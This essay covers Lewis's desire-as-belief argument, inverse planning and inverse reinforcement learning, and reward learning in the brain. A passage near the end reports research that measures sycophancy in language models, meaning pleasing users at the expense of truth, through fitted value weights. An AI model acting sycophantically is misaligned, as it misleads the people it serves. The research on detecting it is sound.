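The philosopher David Hume wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". In *Desire as belief II* (1999), first published in 1996, Lewis takes him to mean that people act to serve their desires and use their beliefs to work out how. In *Desire as belief* (1999), first published in 1988, he describes a case that an opponent of Hume might raise. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is affable, fair-minded and an old friend of one of the voters. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly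 votes for Meane because she believes that this would be good, all things considered. The opponent says that a belief has moved her to act against her desire.

Lewis replies that desires can be warm or cold. The voter feels no enthusiasm for Meane, but a cold desire to hire the best candidate moves her. The opponent could answer that this cold desire is just her belief about what would be good.

Lewis turned this idea into an equation. Let A be a proposition, such as "Meane gets the job", and let G be the proposition that A is good. P(G) is the voter's degree of belief in G, and V(A) is how desirable she finds A on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, every rational person satisfies

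V(A) = P(G)

for every proposition A and whatever else she believes. If the voter is 0.8 confident that hiring Meane would be good, she desires it to degree 0.8. If a bad reference lowers her confidence to 0.6, her desire falls to 0.6 too.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that the thesis has to be about rational people, because ordinary experience would refute it as a claim about everyone. A smoker may be sure that abstaining would be good and still want a cigarette more. They add that "good" needn't mean objectively good. Someone who thinks values depend on desires could read G as "A would satisfy my considered desires", and Lewis's argument would still apply.

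### How the thesis conflicts with learning

Lewis's argument needs one more premise, which Bradley and Stefánsson call Invariance. It is that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This seems plausible, since if it would be a fine thing for Meane to get the job, it is no less fine once Meane has got it. The conflict then follows in four steps:

1. Before the voter hears who got the job, V(A) = P(G) by the thesis.
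2. If she learns that Meane got it, her degree of belief in G becomes P(G | A) by Bayes' rule. The thesis still holds, so A is now desirable to degree P(G | A).
3. By Invariance, A is as desirable after she learns this as it was before.
4. Therefore P(G) = P(G | A).

The last line means that A and G are independent, so learning that Meane got the job doesn't change her confidence that it is good. A person's beliefs might happen to be like this at one moment, but the thesis is supposed to hold whatever she believes. A and G would therefore have to stay independent whatever she learned, and they don't stay independent.

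Suppose the voter is 1/2 confident that Meane got the job and 1/2 confident that this would be good, and that she treats the two as independent. She then asks a well-informed colleague whether at least one is true, and he says yes. His answer rules out one of four equally probable cases.

| | Before she asks | After he says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Meane got the job, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane got the job, and it isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
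| Meane didn't get the job, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(G) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(G given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

According to the thesis, she should now desire Meane's appointment to degree 2/3. But if she then learns that Meane got the job, her confidence that this is good falls back to 1/2, because the appointment is enough to explain why her colleague said yes, and his answer no longer supports G. The thesis then requires her desire to fall to 1/2 as well, which Invariance rules out.

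The problem remains even if desire only has to match belief roughly, because the two can differ greatly, in either direction, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief*. For example, if A and G each start at 0.1, the colleague's yes raises P(G) to about 0.53 but leaves P(G | A) at 0.1. The exceptions are trivial, such as when the voter is already certain whether Meane's appointment would be good.

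### Three ways to keep the idea

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, came to the thesis's defence soon after Lewis's first paper. The simplest repair is to replace the degree of belief with a conditional one:

V(A) = P(G | A)

In the example, the voter now desires Meane's appointment to degree 1/2 throughout. Learning that A is true never changes P(G | A), so this version is consistent with Invariance. However, it gives up the simple link between wanting a thing and believing it good. After her colleague says yes, the voter is 2/3 confident that Meane's appointment would be good but wants it only to degree 1/2. She could explain that she would be less confident it was good if she heard that it had happened. This explanation makes sense, but few people would think of it when they say they value something because it is good.

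Hájek and Pettit suggest instead that the content of "good" depends on the speaker's state of mind. On one such view, "Meane's appointment is good" means "I approve of Meane's appointment". When the voter's beliefs and desires change, the sentence can express a different proposition. The 2/3 in the table is the probability of the proposition the sentence expressed before she asked her colleague, so the thesis no longer requires her desire to match it.

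Lewis had anticipated this and thought it too easy. If we can choose a new proposition for every state of mind, we only have to find one whose probability equals the strength of the person's desire. Hájek and Pettit reply that an easy solution still succeeds, and that some ethical theories give independent reasons to let the proposition change with the state of mind. For example, many people think that the right treatment for a doctor to give is the one that is best in expectation, given her beliefs. On that view, what counts as right for her changes with her beliefs.

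This seems reasonable for "right", but harder to accept for "good". If the voter says that Meane's appointment is good and Neiss says that it isn't, each has reported their own attitude and both can be correct. Hájek and Pettit answer that people may assume their minds work alike, so a difference in attitude is a sign that one of them has made a mistake. This would give the two a reason to keep talking, but it doesn't mean that Neiss denied what the voter said, which is how most people would understand their argument. The same problem arises when the voter changes her mind, since her later belief doesn't contradict her earlier one.

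Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance, on which a related result by Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi, in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), also depends. Lewis was working within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where one can interpret the desirability of a proposition as how welcome the news of its truth would be. Let B be the proposition that a patient's biopsy is clear. It is no news that B is either true or false, so Jeffrey gives that a desirability of 0, and his theory requires that

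P(B) × V(B) + P(not B) × V(not B) = 0

If the patient is 0.5 confident that her biopsy is clear, a clear result might score 10 and a bad one −10. If the doctor's cheerful manner then raises her confidence to 0.9, and the two results stay 20 points apart, the clear result scores 2 and the bad one −18. Once she is certain that the biopsy is clear, the clear result scores 0. Bradley and Stefánsson compare this to Socrates' claim in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't have.

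They are probably right about wanting. It would be odd for the patient to keep wanting a clear result once she knows she has one. But she still values her health, and a man doesn't stop valuing his marriage because he is sure he is married. If V(A) is supposed to measure valuing, Invariance is plausible again and Lewis's argument still has force.

Rejecting Invariance also depends on where the scale's zero is. For Jeffrey, the desirability of A is an average over the ways A could be true, weighted by how probable each is given A. Learning A doesn't change those weights, so if each way keeps the same score, so does A. The clear biopsy's desirability drops to 0 only because the patient's current expectations set the zero. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the ranking of possible worlds needn't change, and argue that the numbers only represent this ranking. Yet they also say that Lewis's thesis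 fixes the scale by what is certainly bad and what is certainly good, and it isn't obvious why that scale should move when the patient gets her result. According to Stefánsson's *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), Jeffrey himself accepted a thesis that implies Invariance.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Lewis's argument is sound. In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) claims to disprove one of the argument's essential assumptions using principles that Lewis held.

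### How good, and how sure

A simpler objection to the thesis doesn't use Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard and may drown. Suppose someone on the boat is 0.9 confident that saving Ann would be good. By the thesis, she desires it to degree 0.9. She also thinks saving both friends would be about twice as desirable as saving one, which means roughly that she'd be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. She would then need to be about 1.8 confident that saving both would be good, but no degree of belief can exceed 1. The thesis therefore allows saving both to be at most a ninth more desirable than saving Ann alone.

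The objection works because the thesis treats goodness as all or nothing, so only a person's confidence can vary. People ordinarily distinguish how good something is from how confident they are that it is good. The smoker may be certain that a cup of tea would be good and only 0.6 confident that a new treatment for her craving would be, and still want the treatment far more. Neither the conditional version nor Hájek and Pettit's avoids this problem. Some philosophers have restated the thesis in causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than what it would be evidence for. Invariance fails there, so Lewis's argument doesn't apply, but the case of Ann and Bob still applies.

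Broome (1991) proposed in *Desire, belief and expectation* that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects it to be good. Suppose the voter thinks that if Meane gets the job, there is a 0.7 chance that things will be good to degree 10 and a 0.3 chance that they will be good to degree 2. She desires Meane's appointment to degree 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. This is the formula for expected utility with degrees of goodness in place of utilities. Broome thinks that followers of Hume and their opponents can both accept it, because they disagree only about what makes one outcome better than another. If the voter's own desires determine the degrees of goodness, those degrees are utilities. If the degrees are facts that she has beliefs about, her beliefs alone determine how much she desires each thing. The calculation is the same either way, so we can't use it to decide whether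 beliefs have replaced utilities.

Even this version may fail. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson let the content of "the world is good to degree 10" shift as a person learns, much as Hájek and Pettit do with "good". This allows them to keep Broome's proposal while still rejecting Invariance.

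Within one decision theory, Lewis's result counts against a natural translation of the everyday thought, in which the strength of a desire equals confidence that its object is good. It doesn't refute the everyday thought, because someone could say that to value health is to believe that health is good, and deny that this belief fixes how strongly a person desires it. The voter could then value Meane's appointment without any equation linking her belief to V(A). But a modeller who wanted to predict her vote would still need to know what she desires, so the model would have to represent her desires separately from her beliefs.

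### Whether people keep the two apart

This dispute is about how people's beliefs about facts relate to their desires or values, and it assumes that people have both as separate things. But ordinary minds may not be divided this way. When asked, people can tell that "I believe my shirt is red" and "I value cheese" are different sorts of statement. The rest of the time, perhaps they mostly attach a general impression of "good" or "bad" to a thing, without separating the judgement that it is good from the facts that might support it.

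The halo effect gives this idea some support. A man who admires a politician may reject every criticism of her, even minor ones he could accept without admiring her any less. If he kept his beliefs separate from his values, he could agree that she is often late and vote for her anyway. Relying on a general impression would also save effort, since he wouldn't have to list the advantages and disadvantages of everything before acting. If people think like this, a model with separate probabilities and utilities might still fit many of their choices, but it would misdescribe how they reach them.

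Few people dispute that values influence beliefs, but it doesn't follow that they are the same state. A mother may know that her son is lazy and unreliable, and may even describe his faults more accurately than his friends do, without loving him any less. Her beliefs about him can change a good deal while her love stays the same, which would be hard to explain if she had only a single overall impression of him.

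Researchers could test how far the two blend in a particular case. By Bayes' rule, the smoker's craving for a cigarette should not affect how much a rattle in the drawer raises her confidence that her packet is there. Researchers could let smokers hear the same rattle either just after a cigarette or after a day without one, and ask how confident they are. Suppose both groups started at 0.5 and agreed on how likely the rattle was if the packet was there and if it wasn't. If those who had gone without were still regularly more confident, a model that infers their beliefs without accounting for their desires would get the beliefs wrong.

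## Inferring beliefs and values from behaviour

People can often tell what a stranger wants and believes by watching him. If a man tries the door of a shop, looks at his watch and walks away, we would guess that he wanted to buy something and thought the shop would be open. Cognitive scientists have built exact models of such guesses using inverse planning. They start with a planner, a rule that turns beliefs and desires into actions, and then work backwards from someone's actions to the beliefs and desires that probably produced them. Computer scientists do something similar in inverse reinforcement learning, usually so that a machine can act on a person's behalf. They estimate the person's reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number.

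### Anchovies or tuna

The planner usually assumes that people tend to choose better actions but sometimes slip. If U(a) is the expected utility of an action a, given what a person believes and wants, the probability that he does a is proportional to

exp(β × U(a))

The number β measures how reliable he is. If β is 0, he picks at random, and as β grows he becomes almost certain to pick the best action. Suppose β is 1 and one of two actions is better by 4. The better one is about 55 times as likely as the other, so he chooses it with probability 0.98.

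Bayes' rule turns this around. The probability of a combination of beliefs and desires, given an action, is proportional to

P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. Suppose the shelf holds one can of each, and the fish he wants is worth 4 to him and the other 0. Before he moves, we are 0.3 confident that he wants anchovies and 0.1 confident that he has mixed up the cans, and we treat the two as independent.

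| Ben wants | He thinks the anchovy can holds | Before he acts | Chance that he takes it | After he takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovies | Anchovies | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Anchovies | Tuna | 0.03 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Tuna | Anchovies | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Tuna | Tuna | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

His action makes it much more likely that he wants anchovies, and it also doubles the probability that he has mixed up the cans, from 0.1 to 0.2. If his sister had told us that he can't stand anchovies, we might have started with a probability of 0.02 that he wants them, instead of 0.3. A mix-up would then be the best explanation, with a probability of 0.74. Our conclusions about his beliefs depend on what we think he wants, and vice versa, much as Lewis had to define "believe" and "want" together.

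The model is also limited to the four explanations in the table. Ben might be buying the can for a neighbour's cat, but the calculation can't produce that explanation unless somebody adds it as a fifth row.

### The food trucks

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared a model of this kind with people's judgements. They showed people short animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, but there are only two parking spaces for them, and a building hides one of the spaces from his office. In one animation, he can see the Korean truck from the start, but he walks past it and round the building. He finds the Lebanese truck there, pauses, and goes back to the Korean one.

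Most people infer that he likes the Mexican truck best, although it never appears. If he had liked Korean food best, he wouldn't have walked on, and if he had liked Lebanese food best, he would have stayed where he was. He must also have thought it fairly likely that the Mexican truck was behind the building, or the walk would not have been worth it. The model represents his desires as one number for each truck and his beliefs as probabilities for what the hidden space contains, and it gives each step a small penalty. He notices whatever is in his line of sight and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule.

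In the first experiment, 16 people from a pool of volunteers at MIT rated how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before he set off, that each truck was in the hidden space or that the space was empty. The table gives the correlation between their average ratings and the predictions of four models across 73 animations.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
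| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The last model predicts ratings without representing a mind. It uses whether the student moves towards a truck's possible location, with ten weights that the researchers fitted to the ratings. It matched judgements of belief about as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues point out that most of its predictions fall into two clusters, with little variation inside each. This criticism is fair, but the evidence for the full model is still stronger for desires than for beliefs.

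Even on desires, the 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. The animations fall into seven types, such as going straight to the nearest truck or checking the hidden space and coming back. Ratings of desire differed mainly between types, and within a type the model's predictions were almost unrelated to the ratings. So the model gets seven broad patterns right, which still counts in its favour, since people's conclusions about each type were not built into it.

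An earlier paper, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), reports correlations of 0.90 and 0.76, but these hardly count as a replication because the two papers probably analyse the same data. Both describe 17 participants, 6 women and 11 men, one of whom misunderstood the instructions. The earlier paper also offers a reason why beliefs are harder to infer. When a woman reaches for a glass, her hand moves towards what she wants, but no movement points to what she believes is in it.

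The earlier paper also plots some animations in which the student takes the long way round the building, a detour that no belief or desire could explain. These account for most of the model's largest errors, and the later analysis leaves such animations out.

In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online had to use the path of someone who could see three food carts to work out where each cart was. They knew that he liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A or B might be closed. Suppose he looks north, walks on until he can see the western spot, and then turns back and eats in the north. The northern cart must be B, because he would have stopped for an open A and would not have come back for C without checking everywhere. The western cart must be A, or he would have gone on to look for A in the east, and it must be closed, or he would have eaten there. People overwhelmingly gave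 this answer, and so did the model. Over 19 paths, the model's predictions correlated 0.91 with people's ratings, against 0.61 for the model that uses only movement. This is better evidence that people reason about minds, since they couldn't work out which cart was where from the direction of his walk alone.

These tasks suit inverse planning very well because the costs are distances, the goals are places, and the researchers can list every belief and desire that matters. Baker and colleagues add that moving through space to get food is an ancient activity, so people may really plan it efficiently. They leave open whether the approach extends to beliefs about other beliefs, such as Harold's opinion of how beautiful Julie wants him to think she is. The smoker's wish not to want cigarettes is at least as different from a preference among food trucks.

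People might naturally say that the student walked round the building because he wanted to see what was there. The model reproduces his walk but does not represent seeing what was there as a separate goal.

The first experiment also had no real student, so its results measure how well the model predicts observers' judgments, which can be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to act rationally even when they don't, which would explain why experiments on human irrationality surprise us.

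### The planner who wants the opposite

Ben's case and the food trucks both depend on assuming that people roughly pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without knowing how rational a person is. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, where p includes all the habits, biases and calculations that lead from R to her conduct. They then suppose that we already know exactly what she would do in every situation. These are three of the pairs that fit:

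1. R gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and p always takes the action with the highest reward.
2. R gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and p always takes the action with the lowest reward.
3. R gives 0 to everything, and p produces her behaviour regardless of reward.

The first describes a planner who always gets what she most wants, and the second describes one who always gets what she least wants. We can do the same to the student by reversing the sign of every number, so that he hates Mexican food most and gets a little pleasure from each step, and assuming that he aims for the worst result. He will still walk past the Korean truck, find the Lebanese one and turn back.

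Watching for longer doesn't help, because the pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. If two reward functions differ only in their zero and unit, it doesn't matter which one we choose, and if they lead to the same actions in one setting but not in others, we can watch the person in another. But if a machine picks the second of the three pairs and then acts to increase her reward, it will try to give her the opposite of what she seeks.

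Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing, and they argue in two steps that this won't identify the right pair:

- Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes only a few more lines of code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But each of the three pairs above is only a few lines longer than a program for the behaviour, so all three are close to the minimum.
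- Given any sensible pair, we can reverse the reward and the planner together, which takes little more than two minus signs. The reversed pair is therefore about as simple as the sensible one.

The argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the right pair was very short. The first step may also matter less if the shortest program for a person's behaviour computes it from her actual goals and biases, because the right pair would then be close to the minimum length too. But the right pair would only tie with the others in that step, and the problem of the reversed pair in the second step would remain.

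### What people already assume about each other

People watching the student assume that he isn't planning to get the lunch he hates. People also constantly judge one another to be irrational, and they often agree in these judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about how minds work, since behaviour alone couldn't have led them to the same judgements. They call these normative assumptions and want to build them into the algorithms that infer values from behaviour.

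Some assumptions linking behaviour to values are easy to suggest. People rarely aim at what they hate. Someone who winces at what she has just said probably regrets it. What a person says she wants, when she is calm and has no reason to lie, is usually what she wants. Lewis proposed to collect platitudes of just this kind, so folk psychology seems to supply the planner, while the exact model is used to work out the consequences. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that nobody could interpret another person at all without assuming she is mostly reasonable. If Kauppinen is right about George, people also draw such assumptions from their own morality, so two observers might build different planners for the same man.

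Writing the assumptions down would still be useful. A researcher who replaces "usually" with 0.9 can check whether people's later choices match their calm statements about nine times in ten. However, she would have to decide which later choices express what people want and which are lapses, which requires another assumption of the same kind.

Biology might provide the planner instead. Some researchers try to explain apparent biases as sensible ways for our ancestors to use limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, but the smoker isn't trying to leave as many descendants as possible.

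### Weak will, or a liking for smoking

Suppose the smoker lights a cigarette on 19 evenings out of 20. With the planner we used for Ben and β at 1, this behaviour implies that her utility for smoking is about 2.9 higher than for abstaining, since ln 19 ≈ 2.9. If she regards all 19 cigarettes as failures, that estimate is badly wrong, because the planner allows only for random slips and hers aren't random.

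A modeller can give her a more human weakness, hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first hours of waiting and more slowly after that. Suppose a reward of size A that is D hours away is now worth A / (1 + D) to her. A cigarette at eight in the evening is a reward of size 5, and going to bed at eleven without having smoked is a reward of size 10.

| Time | Cigarette | Going to bed without having smoked |
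|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 5 / 13 = 0.38 | 10 / 16 = 0.63 |
| 8 p.m. | 5 / 1 = 5.00 | 10 / 4 = 2.50 |

In the morning, a smoker would rather abstain, so she asks a friend to hide her cigarettes. By evening she would rather smoke and asks for them back. If she discounted the future by the same percentage for every hour, she would not change her mind, because being twelve hours closer would raise the values of smoking and abstaining in the same proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues on inferring preferences and biases like hers together from behaviour. If we use a planner that includes this bias, we can conclude that she values abstaining more and has a weak will.

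But a second account fits equally well. In it, she really prefers smoking, but every morning her doctor's warnings and the newspapers frighten her into a plan that she sensibly abandons by evening. Both accounts predict that she will hide the packet at eight in the morning and want it back at eight in the evening. A modeller who lists hyperbolic discounting as a bias but leaves out excessive guilt has chosen the first account before looking at any data.

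It is probably the right choice for this smoker, because even while smoking she says she wishes she didn't want to. But treating what she says as evidence about what she wants requires an assumption that can be wrong. If we always trusted calm reflection, we would conclude that Huckleberry Finn wanted to turn Jim in and was too weak to do it.

### Seeing the same street differently

Someone who misses part of a situation can also appear to want something she doesn't. A pedestrian who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one while she waits to cross. An observer who assumes she does know might infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use this case to argue that what a person values, and even what she can value, depends on the concepts she is using.

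They call a person's simplified picture of a situation a construal, and infer it together with her rewards. In their main example, Alice would much rather have coffee at a small bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, which she could reach by walking through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise this, so she goes to the restaurant. Ordinary inverse planning assumes she knows the way, which leads to the inference that she prefers the restaurant.

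Rane and colleagues studied this using mazes with blue blocks, a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some squares in the blocks are lighter blue and can be walked through, but not every walker notices them. In the hardest case, the walker prefers pink and hasn't noticed the light squares. She reaches the pink goal in the one maze where the way is open and settles for yellow in the other two. A model that inferred only her rewards assigned a high probability to her preferring yellow, while a model that also inferred her construal of the maze correctly identified her preference for pink.

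The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly said the walker preferred pink, and in each of the other three cases at least 98% were right. The fuller model's inferences about rewards correlated 0.970 with people's, compared with 0.757 for the simpler one. These figures rest on only four cases, so they don't prove much. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might not notice the light squares, and that everyone would go to their favourite colour if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use this information, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

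It is also debatable whether the model captures concepts. It represents a construal as a set of expectations about what will happen after each action. Alice might wrongly believe that the building is locked, or it might never have occurred to her that one can walk through buildings. We would correct these two states of mind in different ways, but her expectations are the same in both. One of Rane and colleagues' own examples, a teenager who doesn't know that vaping is as dangerous as smoking, sounds more like a missing belief than a missing concept.

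Their broader claim is still plausible, and it applies to Taylor's two smokers. The one who finds it demeaning to depend on cigarettes couldn't have that complaint without a concept of dependence, or something close to it. If a model describes each evening only as "smokes" or "abstains", no choice of rewards can express what she objects to.

### Why Miriam gets vaccinated

A person also has many attitudes that she will never have a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. An observer has to predict such attitudes from a limited sample of behaviour, which De Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem. He uses "value" broadly, for how much anyone wants any outcome.

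He proposes to infer what people want from other things they want, as well as from what they do. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin wouldn't like a scorpion in his bedroom either, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. Similarly, Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. If being vaccinated has no appeal in itself, how much she wants it depends on the difference she expects it to make. Suppose she gives flu a value of −10 and staying well a value of 0, and thinks that her chance of flu is 0.1 with the vaccine and 0.3 without it. The vaccine is then worth

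(−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.3) = 2

If she were already immune, the same formula would give 0.

Like the shopkeepers' ranking, a utility function wouldn't show Miriam's reason for wanting the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, since it may treat vaccination as rewarding in itself. If she read that this year's vaccine didn't work, a model that rewards vaccination would still predict that she'd go to the clinic. It would also give no reason to expect her to avoid a coughing colleague.

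The formula separates a person's desire to smoke from the beliefs behind it. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who wants to smoke only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. We could predict that he will stop wanting to smoke once he learns the truth, but not if we had only a single number for how much he wants to smoke. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help him to smoke until then.

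He goes further and denies that human values are irreducibly complex, but his argument doesn't establish this. The method explains some wants by others, so it has to start from things people want for their own sake, and his own list of what people care about includes burgers, free speech and the survival of the tiger. Nobody could work out that a man cares about tigers from his wish to avoid flu. Principles don't fit the method well either, because the magistrate who refuses to hear her nephew's case need not be trying to bring anything about. Hutto might also say that we don't reason about the cousin's health at all, because we simply know that hardly anyone likes scorpions. But knowing this kind of thing wouldn't help with a catastrophe that has never happened before, where de Font-Reaulx's method has an advantage.

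### What to say about a bad cake

Models of this kind do better when a situation involves only a few known goals. A woman has baked a cake, and a friend who thinks it deserves one star out of five has to tell her how it tastes. He wants to inform her and to spare her feelings. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, describe a model of polite speech by Yoon and colleagues (2020) that weighs these aims against each other. The probability that he makes a remark grows exponentially with its total utility, as in inverse planning, and the total is a weighted sum of three parts:

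- informational utility, the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out his true opinion
- social utility, the number of stars that she will think he gave her, on average
- presentational utility, which is higher the more clearly he comes across as having the balance of honesty and kindness that he wants to project.

Leave out the third part for the moment, and suppose that the remarks would have these effects on her:

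| Remark | Chance that she infers one star | Stars she infers on average | Total, honesty only | Total, equal weights | Total, kindness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | −0.22 | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 0.40 | 2.2 | −0.92 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.01 | 4.8 | −4.61 | 0.10 | 4.8 |

A speaker who cares only about honesty does best to say that a bad cake was terrible, and one who cares only about kindness does best to say that it was amazing. A speaker who gives the two equal weight does best to say that it wasn't amazing. Yoon and colleagues found that people who were trying to be both informative and kind about bad work used more indirect remarks like this one. Researchers can also reverse the calculation and estimate the weights from what a speaker says.

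Murthy and colleagues did this for language models, AI systems trained to produce text. They gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI stories like the one about the cake and asked them to choose among eight remarks. When the researchers told a model to be informative or to make the listener feel good, the fitted weights moved in the expected directions, and further than people's weights do. Versions that worked through a problem before answering projected more concern for information and less for feelings, a shift of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information).

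The researchers also suggest that the weights can reveal sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of truth. They expected a sycophantic model to put a lot of weight on seeming kind and little on informing people or making them feel better. Models instructed to make someone feel good showed this pattern. The evidence would be stronger if models trained to be sycophantic showed it too. Murthy and colleagues recommend this test but didn't carry it out.

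They also followed two smaller open models, Qwen and Llama, while training them on preference data. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or training method.

The fit is only moderate. On held-out answers from the commercial models, the average squared error was 0.03 with the fitted weights and 0.06 with weights drawn at random. The method also needs a short list of possible remarks, and Murthy and colleagues had technical problems applying it to open-ended language. Yoon and colleagues chose the three aims in advance, from an everyday understanding of why people are polite. So if the friend says the cake wasn't amazing only because he dreads an argument, the model will attribute his remark to concern for her feelings.

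## Reward and prediction in models of the brain

Inverse planning infers what someone wants from her actions. Neuroscientists have tried to model more directly the brain processes that make her want it. Many of their models draw on reinforcement learning, in which a learner discovers from experience which situations and actions lead to reward. According to a rival approach, predictive processing, the brain's basic task is to predict its own sensory input. Both approaches include quantities that look like exact counterparts of wanting, but they split the everyday concept into different parts.

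### Learning from prediction errors

In reinforcement learning, reward is a single number that arrives from moment to moment, and the learner tries to accumulate as much of it as possible. The value function estimates how much reward will follow in total from a given situation. A cheque in the post brings no reward as a piece of paper, but the estimate for opening the envelope is high because of what it leads to. The learner improves its estimates with a rule like this one:

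new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Many versions also discount later rewards, but we can ignore that here.

Suppose a woman who has just started smoking has a cigarette on her balcony and gets a reward of 10. No later reward follows, her estimate for the balcony starts at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.2. The prediction error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the estimate rises to 2. Next time the error is 8 and the estimate rises to 3.6. After many cigarettes the estimate is close to 10 and the error is close to 0, although each cigarette still gives the same reward. If she then goes out and finds the packet empty, the error is about −10 and the estimate falls to about 8.

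She usually has a coffee before she goes out to the balcony. The coffee contains no nicotine, but the first time she does this after the balcony's estimate has reached 10, the error is 0 + 10 − 0 = 10, so the estimate for coffee rises to 2 as well. This is how the models explain why the smell of coffee can eventually make a smoker want a cigarette.

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were given drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once a signal reliably came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead, and their firing dipped if no juice followed. Prediction errors change in the same way, which is one of the main reasons neuroscientists think brains learn by something like the rule above.

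### Wanting, liking and habit

People usually assume that someone who wants a thing expects to like it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that the brain produces wanting and liking through different mechanisms. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, and Berridge uses these reactions to measure liking. When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved even with food beside them. But they licked their lips as much as before when someone put sugar in their mouths.

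This may not measure liking. Rats still lick their lips at sugar after surgeons have disconnected most of the brain above the brainstem, and it isn't obvious that such a rat enjoys anything. Researchers can at least ask people what they enjoy. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, cite research on addiction in which people expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. So a smoker who says she hasn't enjoyed a cigarette for years may well be telling the truth. However, Berridge's "wanting" is narrower than the everyday kind. It is a pull towards something, often triggered by a cue, and is closer to an urge than to a calm wish to see Iceland.

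Wanting can also change faster than the learning rule allows. In an experiment published in 2013, Berridge and a colleague taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of unpleasantly salty water in the mouth. The rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed up to it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in this new condition. Under the learning rule, the lever's estimated value would still have been strongly negative, because nothing had happened to raise it. Some other process must have combined what the lever predicted with what the rats' bodies now needed.

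Habits show the opposite failure, in which behaviour stays the same although the outcome has lost its worth. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams reported experiments in which rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets. He then made the pellets repulsive to some of the rats by feeding them pellets away from the lever and making them ill afterwards. When he let the rats press again, without pellets, those made ill after 100 rewarded presses pressed much less than rats that still liked the pellets. Those made ill after 500 rewarded presses pressed about as much as before. They would not have wanted the pellets, so it would be wrong to infer from their pressing that they did.

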